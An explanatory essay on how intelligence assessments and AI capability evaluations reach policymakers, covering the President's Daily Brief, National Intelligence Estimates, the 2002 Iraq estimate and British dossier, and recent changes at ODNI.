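# How intelligence assessments and AI capability evaluations reach national security decision-makers

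## What is an assessment, and what path does it take to a leader?

An intelligence assessment is a written or spoken judgment about what is true or likely, which analysts make from evidence for policymakers. Policymakers are the elected or appointed officials who make decisions and the senior aides who prepare those decisions. For most of the period since the Second World War, assessments were about foreign armies, leaders and weapons. Since 2023 governments have also tested artificial intelligence systems for dangerous abilities, and officials tend to receive the results in the same form as intelligence, as a one- or two-page summary of much longer work.

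In the United States, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers intelligence abroad and employs many analysts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies, of which WYSO's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) counts 18. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), part of ODNI, writes papers that combine the agencies' views. These include the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a long assessment that the agencies agree on and in which they record their dissents. Britain's nearest counterpart to the NIC is the Joint Intelligence Committee, where agency heads and senior officials from the policy departments agree on assessments for the prime minister and other ministers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department,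 are newer bodies that test AI.

### An assessment and its neighbours

An invented case helps to keep the terms apart. Country X has a military cyber unit, and its neighbour has a power grid.

A raw report is a single item from a single source. Here it is an intercepted message in which an officer of the unit asks a colleague for the network diagrams of the neighbour's grid operator. The message may be genuine, idle talk, or an attempt to deceive. Jack Davis, a former CIA analyst, writes in *Facts, Findings, Forecasts, and Fortune-telling* that he and other veterans sometimes believed highly classified items that turned out to be third-hand speculation or attempts at deception.

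The assessment combines that message with everything else the agencies know. It reads: "The unit is likely preparing the means to cut power in the neighbouring country. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because it rests on two sources." The word "likely" is estimative language, meaning a word that stands for a probability. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive that governs US intelligence writing, defines it as 55 to 80 percent. "Moderate confidence" is a confidence level, which describes how good the evidence is. Confidence is separate from probability, since an analyst can have excellent evidence that an event has a 50 percent chance of happening. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

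A forecast is a claim about the future that can be settled by a stated date, such as "There is a 15 percent chance that the unit causes an outage before 31 December." Davis uses the word more broadly, for any judgment that is based on facts and research findings and comes with a clear argument. He calls a judgment without such support fortune-telling, even if it turns out right, because the reader can't tell careful reasoning from a hunch.

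US analysts are supposed to stop short of recommendations such as "Warn the grid operator and send engineers." The concern is politicization, which means distorting an assessment, or how it is presented, to suit a policy someone already prefers. An analyst who has argued for sending engineers has a stake in the threat being real. Gomez (2023), in *Intelligence and Policymaking*, distinguishes pressure on the analyst from distortion by managers or policymakers after the analysis is finished, and sees little that the agencies can do about such distortion.

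A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do under stated conditions. Testers take a model that the unit could plausibly rent, place it in a replica of a grid operator's network, and count how often it reaches the control computer. It succeeds in three of ten attempts.

### How testers evaluate an AI model

Most evaluations that reach governments concern frontier models, the most capable at the time. Testers first choose tasks that stand in for the danger they care about. In the invented case, they hide a file on the control computer, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the file. Next they decide which tools the model gets, whether it has internet access, and how much time or computing it can use. The tools might include a command line, hacking software and a way to keep notes. A program called a scaffold or harness passes each of the model's commands to the machine and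 returns the output to the model, until the model finishes or reaches its time or computing limit.

Testers run many such attempts because the same model takes a different route each time it does the same task. Scoring is easy when a program can check for the hidden file. When a program can't check the work, as with a written plan, human experts or a second AI model grade it against a list of criteria, so the score also depends on the grader.

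A result of three successes in ten attempts can be reported in several ways. The success rate per attempt is 30 percent. But an attacker who can try ten times needs only one success, and at that rate, if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. The 30 percent estimate is also imprecise because ten attempts are so few, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 65 percent. Some testers instead report a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon at 50 percent means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the model itself runs.

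Every such figure needs caveats, which state the limits of the finding. For example, the replica network may have had no one defending it, or the testers may have switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers encounter.

In some respects the testers have an easier job than the analysts. They can run the model again, and another team with access can repeat the work. Analysts can't repeat events in Country X, and its officers are doing their best to hide. But the testers are answering a narrower question. A result of three in ten doesn't show whether the unit has the model, whether it wants to cut the power, or whether the real grid resembles the replica. Failure is also weaker evidence than success, because a low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers gave it poor tools.

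Going from "three in ten" to "the grid is in danger" requires a judgment, and that judgment is an assessment whatever the job title of the person who makes it. ODNI's directive requires intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, state the assumptions their argument depends on and weigh alternatives. The directive does not bind testers at CAISI and AISI, which are not intelligence agencies.

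### From question to briefing

Official accounts describe the path of an assessment as a loop. CIA's *The intelligence cycle* lists five steps: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination. ODNI adds evaluation as a sixth. In these accounts, policymakers start the loop by deciding which issues need an answer. Gomez, who spent more than twenty years in and around US intelligence, reports that policymakers rarely do this and that managers or analysts often choose the topics themselves.

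An analyst then drafts the assessment. ODNI's directive calls for the analyst to put the main message first, separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and note how the judgment differs from previously published analysis. In the invented case, the analyst would have to state whether the agencies had earlier thought the cyber unit harmless.

The draft then goes through coordination, in which analysts at other agencies read it, object, and propose changes. ODNI wants significant differences brought to the reader's attention. But James Steinberg, who was deputy national security adviser under Bill Clinton and deputy secretary of state under Barack Obama, complained in *The Policymaker's Perspective* (2014) that the search for consensus blurs judgments and pushes minority views into footnotes. He wanted the disagreements in the executive summary, since that is what policymakers mostly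 read.

Managers edit the result, often at several levels, and Gomez notes that these reviews can be too slow to keep up with events. The finished text may become an item in the President's Daily Brief (PDB), the classified daily collection of short items for the president and a few chosen officials. It may instead be a memo to one person or an NIE. An NIE opens with a summary called the key judgments, which is often the only part a senior reader sees. Sometimes an analyst or briefer delivers the assessment in person and takes questions.

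The last step is feedback. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* describes customers' comments as an important part of evaluation, but policymakers have little time to give any.

This process depends on the agencies' cooperation, as the past two years have shown. According to *'Little lily pads'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the CIA had been the main author of NIC assessments but stopped co-authoring them in 2025. Two people familiar with the matter said that the council's output had slowed, and five current and former officials said that none of its assessments had focused on the war in Iran. But an ODNI official said that production was close to its historic trend, and a CIA spokesperson said that the agency participates fully. Another version of the story, *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026), cites an intelligence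 official as saying that the CIA has begun co-authoring some assessments again. Most of these accounts come from unnamed officials, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

ODNI has meanwhile shrunk. *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the cut in July, shortly before Jay Clayton became director. In October Clayton also took over the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). On AI, at least, the official who oversees the assessments now also leads the policy discussion, which fits awkwardly with a system that separates assessment from recommendation.

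### The policymaker's day

In 1989 and 1990, as the Soviet bloc collapsed, Robert Blackwill ran European and Soviet affairs on the National Security Council staff, the president's foreign-policy staff. He was often at his desk from seven in the morning until ten at night. He told Davis, in *A Policymaker's Perspective On Intelligence Analysis*, that in two years he had not read a single National Intelligence Estimate and knew of only one colleague who might have. He spent sixty seconds a day on the National Intelligence Daily, a classified newspaper for senior officials, to see what members of Congress might leak. He took an interest in the President's Daily Brief because the president read it. Otherwise he read the press, cables from overseas, messages from foreign counterparts and many drafts of rival policy papers, and he also had dozens of phone calls to handle.

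He explained that skipping an NIE carried no penalty and did not stop him getting anything done. He did value work made for him, such as a cable that CIA analysts wrote overnight so that he had it at breakfast in Europe, or a briefing on the domestic troubles of a leader the president was about to meet. He liked briefings because he could ask questions. He also welcomed analysts' advice on tactics for a policy already settled but pushed back when they began recommending policy, so assessment and recommendation were less separate in his office than the rules suggest.

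Blackwill describes himself as an unusual case, but the CIA's historians heard much the same from dozens of other former officials. CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014) concludes that the more general and routine the product, the less it helps any particular policymaker, and that policymakers work mostly with unclassified material. A 2023 survey of policymakers that Gomez cites was more favorable. Over 73 percent of respondents said they consumed intelligence daily, and satisfaction was very high. But they also said it had less influence on their daily decisions, and 52 percent said they used open sources for everyday information. These findings could both be true if officials read a lot of short daily intelligence but few of the long papers.

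Steinberg describes policymakers who take office with goals already set, want certainty that analysts cannot give, and have often met the foreign leaders in question when the analysts have not. Davis reports that such officials regard themselves as the "analysts of last resort" and want solid information from which to reach their own conclusions. One of them, who was spending more than sixty hours a week on a negotiation, took offence when the CIA sent him an article recounting that week's events in the talks.

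Leaders' firm prior views sometimes come from experience rather than stubbornness. *U.S. Intelligence and Policymaking* (Best, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report on the Iraq war, describes an August 2002 speech in which Vice President Dick Cheney recalled that, before the 1991 Gulf War, analysts had told him Saddam Hussein was at least five and perhaps ten years from a nuclear weapon. Cheney said it emerged after the war that Saddam might have been within a year of one. A reader who remembers such an error will discount the next reassuring estimate, though in 2002 doing so led Cheney further from the truth.

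### Reach, uptake and effect

Saying that an assessment "informed" a decision is vague, and the terms reach, uptake and effect are more precise. An assessment has reach if it was delivered, uptake if the policymaker understood and believed it, and effect if it changed what was done.

Suppose the paper on Country X goes to the neighbour's energy minister. It has reach once it arrives in her evening folder. If she falls asleep before reading it, it has no uptake. If she reads and accepts it, uptake has succeeded too. But if she had already sent engineers to the grid after a storm, and would have kept them there anyway, the paper had no effect even though she believed it. She may also misread "likely preparing the means" as "about to attack" and shut down half the network. The paper would then have changed what she did, but through a judgment it didn't contain.

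The influence of intelligence on the decision to go to war in Iraq is disputed. Intelligence clearly reached the Bush administration, which used it throughout its speeches. But Best observes that some senior officials took office already convinced that Saddam Hussein was a continuing threat, and that intelligence may not have been the central factor in policy. Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence officer and a critic of the war, went further and argued that the administration used intelligence "to justify a decision already made".

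There is less evidence at each successive stage. A distribution list shows reach. Measuring uptake requires an interview or a test of what the reader understood. Measuring effect requires knowing what the policymaker would have done without the paper, and officials who say in surveys that intelligence influenced their decisions are guessing about that too.

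## How does a daily brief shape what a president takes from it?

Analysts write the President's Daily Brief (PDB) with the president in mind, and the president decides which other senior officials read it, how long the items run and whether someone explains them in person. David Priess, a former CIA officer and historian of the brief, notes in *The US President's daily dose of intelligence* (Engelsberg Ideas) that every president since 1964 has changed its format, its readership or both. Those choices affect which facts reach the president, how certain they look and whether he can ask about them.

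### How an item gets into the brief

The most detailed public account of the process is a CIA description of how it produced the brief, attached to Marshall (1970), *Transmittal of Memorandum on President's Reading Package*, which reviewed the president's morning reading for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. A staff of four wrote the brief, with two on duty each day. They arrived by nine, went through the overnight cables, and sat in on the morning meetings of the CIA's regional divisions. After lunch they took drafts from a more widely read CIA daily, cut unnecessary words, added a paragraph or two of interpretation to some, and rewrote others to make the message more pointed. Starting at four, three levels of managers, ending with the director of the CIA, asked for further changes. One writer came back at one in the morning to update the text, and couriers left with the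 printed copies at six.

The White House could also influence the brief's contents. In the CIA's example, a duty officer in the Situation Room, the White House's watch center, called overnight to suggest dropping an item because the president already knew about the topic, and the writer dropped it.

The staff had no firm criteria for choosing items. One or two were obvious on any given day. Others covered surprises, such as coups, or topics of lasting interest, such as Vietnam and Soviet missile tests. The staff included some items partly so that no one could later accuse the agency of failing to warn. They got little guidance from the White House, and Marshall thought their choices depended largely on what the New York Times and the wire services were covering. That is an odd basis for choosing what goes into a secret publication, though a president does need to know what lies behind the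 day's news.

In 1970 the CIA did not formally coordinate the items with other agencies. The brief now belongs to ODNI, which is supposed to make sure that dissenting agencies get a hearing. The CIA still writes the overwhelming majority of the items, according to Orpett, Curlee and colleagues (2026), in *What's Happening at ODNI?*

The briefer carries questions back to the analysts. Julia Curlee, who briefed from the PDB during Trump's first term, describes part of the job as turning a policymaker's raw question into one that the agencies can answer objectively. In the invented case of Country X, a president might ask, "Should we warn the neighbour?" The agencies aren't supposed to give policy advice, so the briefer should keep the president's concern but ask something they can answer, such as "How would the cyber unit react if the neighbour tightened its defences?" Curlee adds that the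 policymaker's preferred answer is often obvious, so the briefer also has to keep that preference out of the wording.

### Fitting the form to the reader

In June 1961 President Kennedy's military aide told two CIA officers that the existing publications had too much jargon and not enough of what the president needed. He wanted one short document that Kennedy could fold into a suit pocket. The officers produced a prototype overnight, and Kennedy read the first issue of the President's Intelligence Checklist that Saturday. Kennedy's staff had kept Lyndon Johnson off the reading list when he was vice president, and as president he was unenthusiastic about a product made for his predecessor. In December 1964 the CIA redesigned it, renamed it the President's Daily Brief, and delivered it late in the day because Johnson liked to read at night.

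The figures below come from Priess, from Helgerson, in *Getting to Know the President*, and from CIA's *The President’s Daily Brief*.

| President | Form | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | Pocket-sized; the first issue had seven pages and 14 items, most of them no longer than two sentences | A few White House aides, later also the secretaries of state and defense |
| Johnson | Redesigned and renamed, for evening reading | Fewer than a dozen by mid-1965 |
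| Nixon | About ten legal-size pages or more, with a table of contents | At one point only Nixon and Kissinger |
| Ford | Often close to 20 pages, with a daily CIA briefer until November 1975 | Slightly more than under Nixon |
| Carter | Written, with as much highly sensitive material as possible | Four officials besides Carter |
| Clinton | Mostly read, with few briefings | More than two dozen |
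| George W. Bush | Some reading, then discussion with the briefer | Six at first |
| Obama | Tablet; typically four articles of 1½ to 2 pages | More than 50 by the end, in three versions |
| Trump, first term | Usually three one-page items, which a briefer summarized aloud | More than 40 early on |

Carter kept the brief's reading list short to protect secrets, so that the brief could contain more of them. But Kennedy found within months that a short list limited the advice he could get. When he questioned his secretaries of state and defense about items they had never seen, they could not give him useful answers, so he added both men to the list.

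The right length for a brief depends on what the reader already knows. When Kissinger first saw the brief, in December 1968, he complained that the prose was too elliptical and the choice of topics too random. The CIA had been writing for Johnson, who had followed the topics for years and could fill in the background. The agency made a longer version for Nixon with the same substance, and published both versions during the last weeks of Johnson's term.

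### What Nixon read

The longer version did not win Nixon over. His morning package contained the CIA's brief and a separate memorandum, which the Situation Room and the National Security Council staff prepared for Kissinger's signature. Marshall concluded that this memorandum was probably the only part Nixon regularly read. FAS's *An Intimate Look at the President’s Daily Brief (1970)* quotes Marshall's report of a "widely shared suspicion that the President does not ever read the CIA PDBs".

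Only about a third of the items in the brief also appeared in Kissinger's memorandum, so Nixon may never have seen the other two-thirds. Marshall warned Kissinger that he would be in trouble if the president missed something important because it had appeared only in the brief. The secretaries of state and defense also received the brief and might have assumed that Nixon had read the same items.

The evidence that Nixon didn't read the brief is indirect. Marshall interviewed the people who prepared the package and surveyed Nixon's notes in the margins, which appeared in about one package in six. Nixon could have read the others without writing on them, but Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, also said he was never sure how often Nixon glanced at the brief.

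Kissinger's memorandum was popular partly because it mixed intelligence with policy analysis, which CIA analysts were supposed to avoid. About 60 percent of its items came from the National Security Council staff. One group of staff members told Marshall that they valued the chance to prepare the president for subjects they planned to raise soon. Even if each of these items was accurate, the selection could tilt the president toward their view. The staff also screened much of Kissinger's own reading. CIA's *Interviews of NSC/White House Staff Members* records that they condensed intelligence products for him because he had so little time.

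Marshall proposed adding a list of the brief's other items to the memorandum, so that Nixon would at least know what he was skipping. He also suggested something more radical, a television screen that would start with a summary, show more detail when the reader pressed buttons, and automatically record what he had read. He admitted that top executives tended to dislike gadgets. Four decades later Obama read his brief on a tablet, with links to further material.

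### What short items leave out

The case for short items is that presidents read them. Even Robert Blackwill, who skipped the long estimates, paid attention to the brief because the president did. The one-page limit also forces analysts to decide what matters. But to meet it, they often cut the caveats, the sourcing, or any account of what has changed since the last item. Two investigations after 2001 examined how this affected readers.

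On 6 August 2001 President George W. Bush received an item headlined "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of that summer's threats pointed to the United States, and the CIA wrote the item in response. Two of the analysts involved saw it as a chance to tell him that the danger was current and serious.

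But Bush told the commission that the item was historical in nature, and that he had already known al-Qaeda was dangerous. Much of the text did concern the past, including Bin Ladin's statements after 1997 and a failed plot against Los Angeles airport. The item also reported that the FBI was conducting about 70 full investigations it considered related to Bin Ladin, a number Bush remembered finding heartening. The commission later found that the count was generous, since it included closed cases, one investigation of a dead man, and fund-raising cases.

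The one-page item gave Bush no way to tell what "70 investigations" meant or that the number was unreliable. It also didn't give a probability for an attack or state plainly that the analysts considered the threat current. A better item might have changed what Bush believed, but it is much less certain that it would have changed what happened, because the analysts had no date, place or method to give him. The commission found no sign that he and his top advisers again discussed the possibility of an al-Qaeda attack in the United States before 11 September.

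In the second case, the daily items made a threat look better established than it was. After the invasion of Iraq turned up no stockpiles of banned weapons, Bush appointed a commission under Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal judge. The commission reported in 2005 that the daily items on Iraq had been, if anything, more alarmist and less nuanced than the much-criticized estimate of October 2002. It blamed "attention-grabbing headlines" and a "drumbeat of repetition", which gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources. In some cases the agencies sent senior policymakers the original claim but not the later information that cast doubt on it.

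Repetition can make a reader too confident. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that a country does or doesn't have a weapons program. He then sees five items, each reporting evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the program exists. If the five are independent, the odds double five times, to 32 to 1, and he should be about 97 percent sure. If all five rest on one informant's story, the odds double only once, and he should be about 67 percent sure. If an item describes its source only as "a reliable source", he can't tell which calculation applies.

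Few of the Iraq items are public, so outsiders can't check the commission's reading of them. The problem it describes is easy to fix in principle, because writers could state in one sentence that an item rests on the same source as last week's. But that sentence makes the news less exciting, and the writers want to hold the president's attention. To the commission, the daily reports seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep their most important customer interested.

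### The case for talking

A briefer in the room can supply what the page leaves out. If the president asks how many sources there are, the briefer can answer on the spot or at the next session.

Trump's first term is the best-documented example. Ted Gistaro, his first briefer, said of the brief: "He touched it. He doesn't really read anything." In response, the agencies shortened the written version and moved material they might once have printed into background notes for the briefer. The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified records, obtained ODNI memos from 2016 and 2017 that called for many pictures, "one(ish)" pages and few acronyms. By the middle of the term, Trump was taking two sessions a week, averaging 45 minutes each. His briefer gave him a one-page outline of the topics and a set of graphics, and talked him through them.

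Beth Sanner, who succeeded Gistaro, defended this approach in a 2025 interview with The Cipher Brief. She argued that six unrelated items are hard to absorb, and that a briefer with a few days between sessions can combine reports from several agencies into a connected story. She also thought an intelligence officer could bring unwelcome news more easily than the president's aides, who had strong reasons to please him. She said Trump never got upset with her for disagreeing.

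Some evidence suggests that this approach worked. In his first session as president, Trump recalled the key points of earlier items on Libyan oil and Afghanistan, and asked his policy staff to use the Afghanistan findings. But James Clapper, the director of national intelligence until Trump took office, found that during the transition an hour's discussion might contain eight or nine minutes of real intelligence. His estimate may not hold for the later sessions, which used outlines and graphics.

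A caveat can also be lost when the president hears it in person. On 6 January 2017, Clapper and other agency heads briefed Trump for an hour and a half on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Clapper told him that the agencies had not assessed whether the interference affected the result. Trump and his team then publicly claimed that the report had found "absolutely no effect" on the outcome. They may have misunderstood Clapper or preferred their own version.

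Oral briefing also gives the briefer and her superiors a lot of discretion. Sanner pointed out that a director who wanted to slant the analysis could tell the briefer to leave an item out, or contradict her when she finished. A president who doesn't read the brief has no text to check the briefing against. Clinton took almost no briefings, but he read the brief, and Sanner considered reading a useful safeguard that Trump lacked.

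### The brief since 2025

The brief's management has changed repeatedly in Trump's second term. Tulsi Gabbard, his first director of national intelligence, left in June 2026. Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security experience, was acting director for 40 days, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton 51 to 47 in July, and he took office in August. These changes are public record, but the claim that CIA Director John Ratcliffe is in practice the president's main intelligence adviser rests on current and former officials, some unnamed. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) relays a New York Times report, also based on such officials' accounts, that Clayton scrapped a plan to turn the office of the official who oversees the brief into a private dining room.

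In May 2025 Gabbard moved to transfer assembly of the brief from CIA headquarters to her own office, which said the president would get more timely intelligence as a result. Sanner expected the opposite, because the editors, the graphics staff and the technicians who prepared the briefers' tablets worked in the CIA's building, and she doubted they could work as well from a distance. It's unclear how much of the work moved. The CIA's assurance that it participates fully, reported by Reuters and carried by The Straits Times, also covers the brief, but it would be true wherever the editors work.

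NBC News reported in May 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Gabbard had considered a video version of the president's daily brief that would resemble a Fox News broadcast. Her office called the report false.

Politico counted 12 briefing sessions for Trump between his inauguration in January 2025 and early May, or less than one a week. In the first five weeks of his first term, he had averaged 2.5 a week. When Politico asked, the White House did not give a different number but said the president was in constant touch with his national security team and received classified briefings through them. Sanner thought he needed three sessions a week. Politico's count covers only the first months of the term and doesn't include what his aides told him between sessions.

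Those aides matter more when the president neither reads the brief nor hears it often. In Trump's first term, Sanner did not worry about the days between briefings, because several people in the West Wing read the brief every day and any of them could bring him urgent news. Priess relays a CNN report that the second Trump administration has tightly restricted access to the brief, although the number of current readers is not public. If the report is right, fewer people can now alert the president, and he depends more on what each of them chooses to tell him.

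## How are long intelligence estimates condensed for leaders?

Writers of the President's Daily Brief start with a page or two. A National Intelligence Estimate averages nearly fifty pages, which its writers have to condense into a few pages of key judgments. The government occasionally publishes an unclassified version as well. Caveats and dissents can disappear each time someone shortens the text. The best-known examples of the problems this causes are the estimates on Iraq in 2002 and Iran in 2007.

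### How the agencies write an estimate

*Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress, describes the steps in producing an estimate. After someone in the executive branch or Congress requests one, the NIC circulates terms of reference, which set out the main questions and divide up the drafting. For Country X, the questions might be what the cyber unit could do to the neighbour's grid and when the country's leaders would order an attack. An answer to only the first question could look alarming even if the leaders had no intention of attacking.

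One or more analysts write a draft. Agency representatives check the quality of the sources with the people who collected the intelligence. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* describes this step as a way to keep out erroneous information. Senior officials from all the agencies then coordinate the text. If an agency can't accept a judgment and the others won't change it, the agency can record an alternative view. Officials call this a footnote, though it may take up several paragraphs of the main text.

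The agency heads then review and approve the estimate, and its conclusions become the official position of the director of national intelligence. The estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. According to the Belfer Center, the process normally takes several months and sometimes more than a year.

Even a full estimate leaves out information its readers may need, because it covers foreign developments and not US plans or forces. In late 1990, intelligence assessments other than NIEs, which also left out US plans and forces, predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against the war largely because of these predictions, but the ground fighting ended within days. A former committee staff member complained that nobody had told the senators about US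 capabilities such as stealth aircraft.

Some intelligence officials doubt that estimates are worth the effort. John McLaughlin, who ran the process as deputy director of central intelligence, told the 9/11 Commission that negotiation waters down the judgments. An internal review in 2004 found that estimates mostly compile what the same analysts have already written, and that with few exceptions they have had little influence on policy debates.

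The key judgments have to be much shorter than the text behind them. Suppose the body of the Country X estimate explains that one of its two sources has no direct access to the cyber unit, and that one agency thinks the officer wanted the network diagrams for a defensive exercise. The first key judgment might read, "Country X is likely preparing the means to cut power in the neighbouring country." This accurately reports the majority's conclusion, but a reader who stops there learns nothing about the weak source or the dissent. Including both would take forty words, and doing the same for fifteen judgments would add 600 words, which is more than a page.

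### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002 Congress was about to debate whether to authorize war with Iraq. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for an NIE on Iraq's weapons programs and armed forces, how a US attack would likely affect neighbouring countries, and how Saddam Hussein would likely respond. George Tenet, who as director of central intelligence then oversaw all the US intelligence agencies, ordered the work on 12 September. Analysts at the agencies received a draft on 23 September and held a one-day meeting on 25 September to settle their differences. The agency heads approved the estimate on 1 October.

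The drafters could work this fast because they mostly repeated judgments from earlier papers, but they had little time to re-examine the evidence. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons depended mainly on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

The estimate was about 90 pages long, with some five pages of key judgments. The agencies wrongly judged, with no dissent, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They also judged that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The main dissents concerned the nuclear program.

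Iraq had been trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminum tubes. Most agencies, including the CIA, believed Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought this unlikely, partly because the tubes matched the dimensions of those Iraq already used in artillery rockets. But other evidence led it to agree that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) also thought the tubes were not for centrifuges, and it saw no "compelling case" that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get a bomb. After the war, investigators concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

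The key judgments included both dissents. The Energy Department's view appeared in a sentence in parentheses and INR's in a longer passage at the end, so anyone who read all five pages would have known that the agencies disagreed about the nuclear program.

Another of INR's objections was much harder to find. The body of the estimate mentioned reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. INR considered them "highly dubious", but its comment was in an annex about the tubes, roughly sixty pages after the passage on uranium. In July 2003 White House officials told reporters that neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the entire estimate. By then Bush had used the uranium claim in his 2003 State of the Union address, citing the British government. According to Best, Rice's deputy, Stephen Hadley, later conceded that the claim did not belong in the speech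 because US analysts had doubts about it.

On 4 October 2002 the CIA published a white paper based on the classified estimate. The white paper kept much of the estimate's wording but left out several caveats to its judgments.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Opening claim | "We judge that" Iraq has continued its weapons programs | Iraq has continued its weapons programs |
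| Chemical agents | Probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500, with a warning that the agencies had little specific information | Probably a few hundred metric tons, without the warning |
| Aluminum tubes | Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges; Energy and INR disagreed | Most specialists thought they were for centrifuges; "some" disagreed |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence disagreed that their main purpose was to spread chemical or biological agents | No dissent |
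| Attacks on the United States | Iraq appeared to be holding back for now, but would probably try if the regime feared for its survival | No such judgment |

The CIA declassified the judgment about attacks on the United States three days later, in a letter to Senator Bob Graham, the committee's chairman. The Senate committee found that the white paper had exaggerated and distorted the evidence Congress had received days earlier, according to *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004).

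The CIA had to protect its sources, which might explain why it left technical details about the tubes out of the white paper. But including the warning about how little the agencies knew would not have revealed any source. Omitting "we judge" may have been a stylistic choice, since it's unclear who "we" would be in a government pamphlet, but it presented an opinion as a fact. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report still attributes the opening sentences to the estimate while quoting the white paper's wording.

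Members of Congress could read the classified text in guarded rooms before they voted on 10 and 11 October. The Washington Post reported in 2004, citing aides responsible for the copies, that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary. That count doesn't show how many read the summary or how many relied on briefings from their staff.

Less is known about what executive branch policymakers received. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on more than 30,000 pages of documents and interviews with over 200 people. But the White House refused to hand over the relevant PDB items, and the committee said it therefore couldn't fully determine whether the agencies' judgments had properly reached those policymakers.

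Legislators who read all 90 pages would have learned more about the nuclear dispute, but they would still have concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, quotes the committee's finding that the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". A more careful summary would have repeated those errors. The reason analysts overstated the case is disputed. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concludes that the shift from earlier assessments suggests undue influence by policymakers but does not prove it.

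The judgments became even simpler in speeches. Best cites a press account of a White House group, mostly communications specialists, that wanted more gripping images and stories than cautiously worded intelligence could provide. But Secretary of State Colin Powell did acknowledge the dispute over the tubes in his February 2003 speech to the United Nations. He argued that Iraq had no business buying them for any purpose.

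### The British dossier

The British government published its own dossier on 24 September 2002, a week before the US agencies approved their estimate. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) took responsibility for the text, and Prime Minister Tony Blair signed a foreword. He wrote that he believed the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons.

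The committee's classified papers were more cautious than the dossier. In March 2002 it had called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy", and in early September it warned that intelligence remained limited and that much of its paper rested on judgment. The dossier left out most of these warnings. In July 2004, an official review of the intelligence led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, called their loss "a serious weakness". The review found that the dossier went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, though not beyond them, and might have made the evidence seem fuller and firmer than it was.

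The best-known example was the claim that Iraq could have some of its chemical and biological weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them. Intelligence officials believed the report behind it referred to battlefield munitions, such as shells, but the dossier didn't mention this. Some British newspapers took the claim to mean that Iraq could hit British bases in Cyprus within 45 minutes. Butler's committee thought the JIC should not have included the claim without explaining what it was believed to refer to.

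The committee also criticized the decision to publish the dossier in the JIC's name. Because the JIC had a reputation for careful secret assessments, its name led people to rely on the intelligence more than was justified. The dossier also contained the disputed uranium claim that Bush later attributed to the British government. Butler's committee considered that claim well founded on the intelligence available to Britain.

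### Recorded dissent and agreed text

Specialists in Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff had objected to the dossier before publication. Brian Jones, who led its experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, wrote on 19 September that the wording on the 45-minute claim and on chemical weapons production was too strong. His managers told him that another report, too sensitive for his team to see, settled the question of production. The Secret Intelligence Service later withdrew that report as unreliable. Butler's committee found that Jones had been right to raise his concern about the 45-minute claim, and that his managers should have arranged for his experts to see the report.

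In the United States, an agency head who shared Jones's doubts could have recorded a dissent in the estimate. The JIC instead issues a single agreed text. When its members disagree, they look for wording everyone can accept, or they describe more than one interpretation without attributing them to departments. Jones's objections never reached the JIC, and readers of the dossier could not know that the government's specialists considered it too strong.

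Recorded dissent lets readers judge who is likely to be right. Most agencies had no centrifuge experts, so a policymaker who knew that Energy disagreed with the majority about the tubes had good reason to ask further questions. Dissents can also start a debate. Schmitt, in *Truth to Power?*, cites the 9/11 Commission's argument that a new estimate on terrorism, which would have been the first since 1995 apart from a perfunctory update, could have drawn attention to disagreements about Bin Ladin before the 2001 attacks.

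An agency may dissent to protect its own interests. Judgments about foreign forces can affect what a military service gets to buy, and Schmitt adds that the CIA built some of its Cold War prestige on correcting the Pentagon. Dissents also let policymakers pick whichever view suits them. They are easy to weaken in a summary, as the white paper did when it referred to Energy and INR only as "some".

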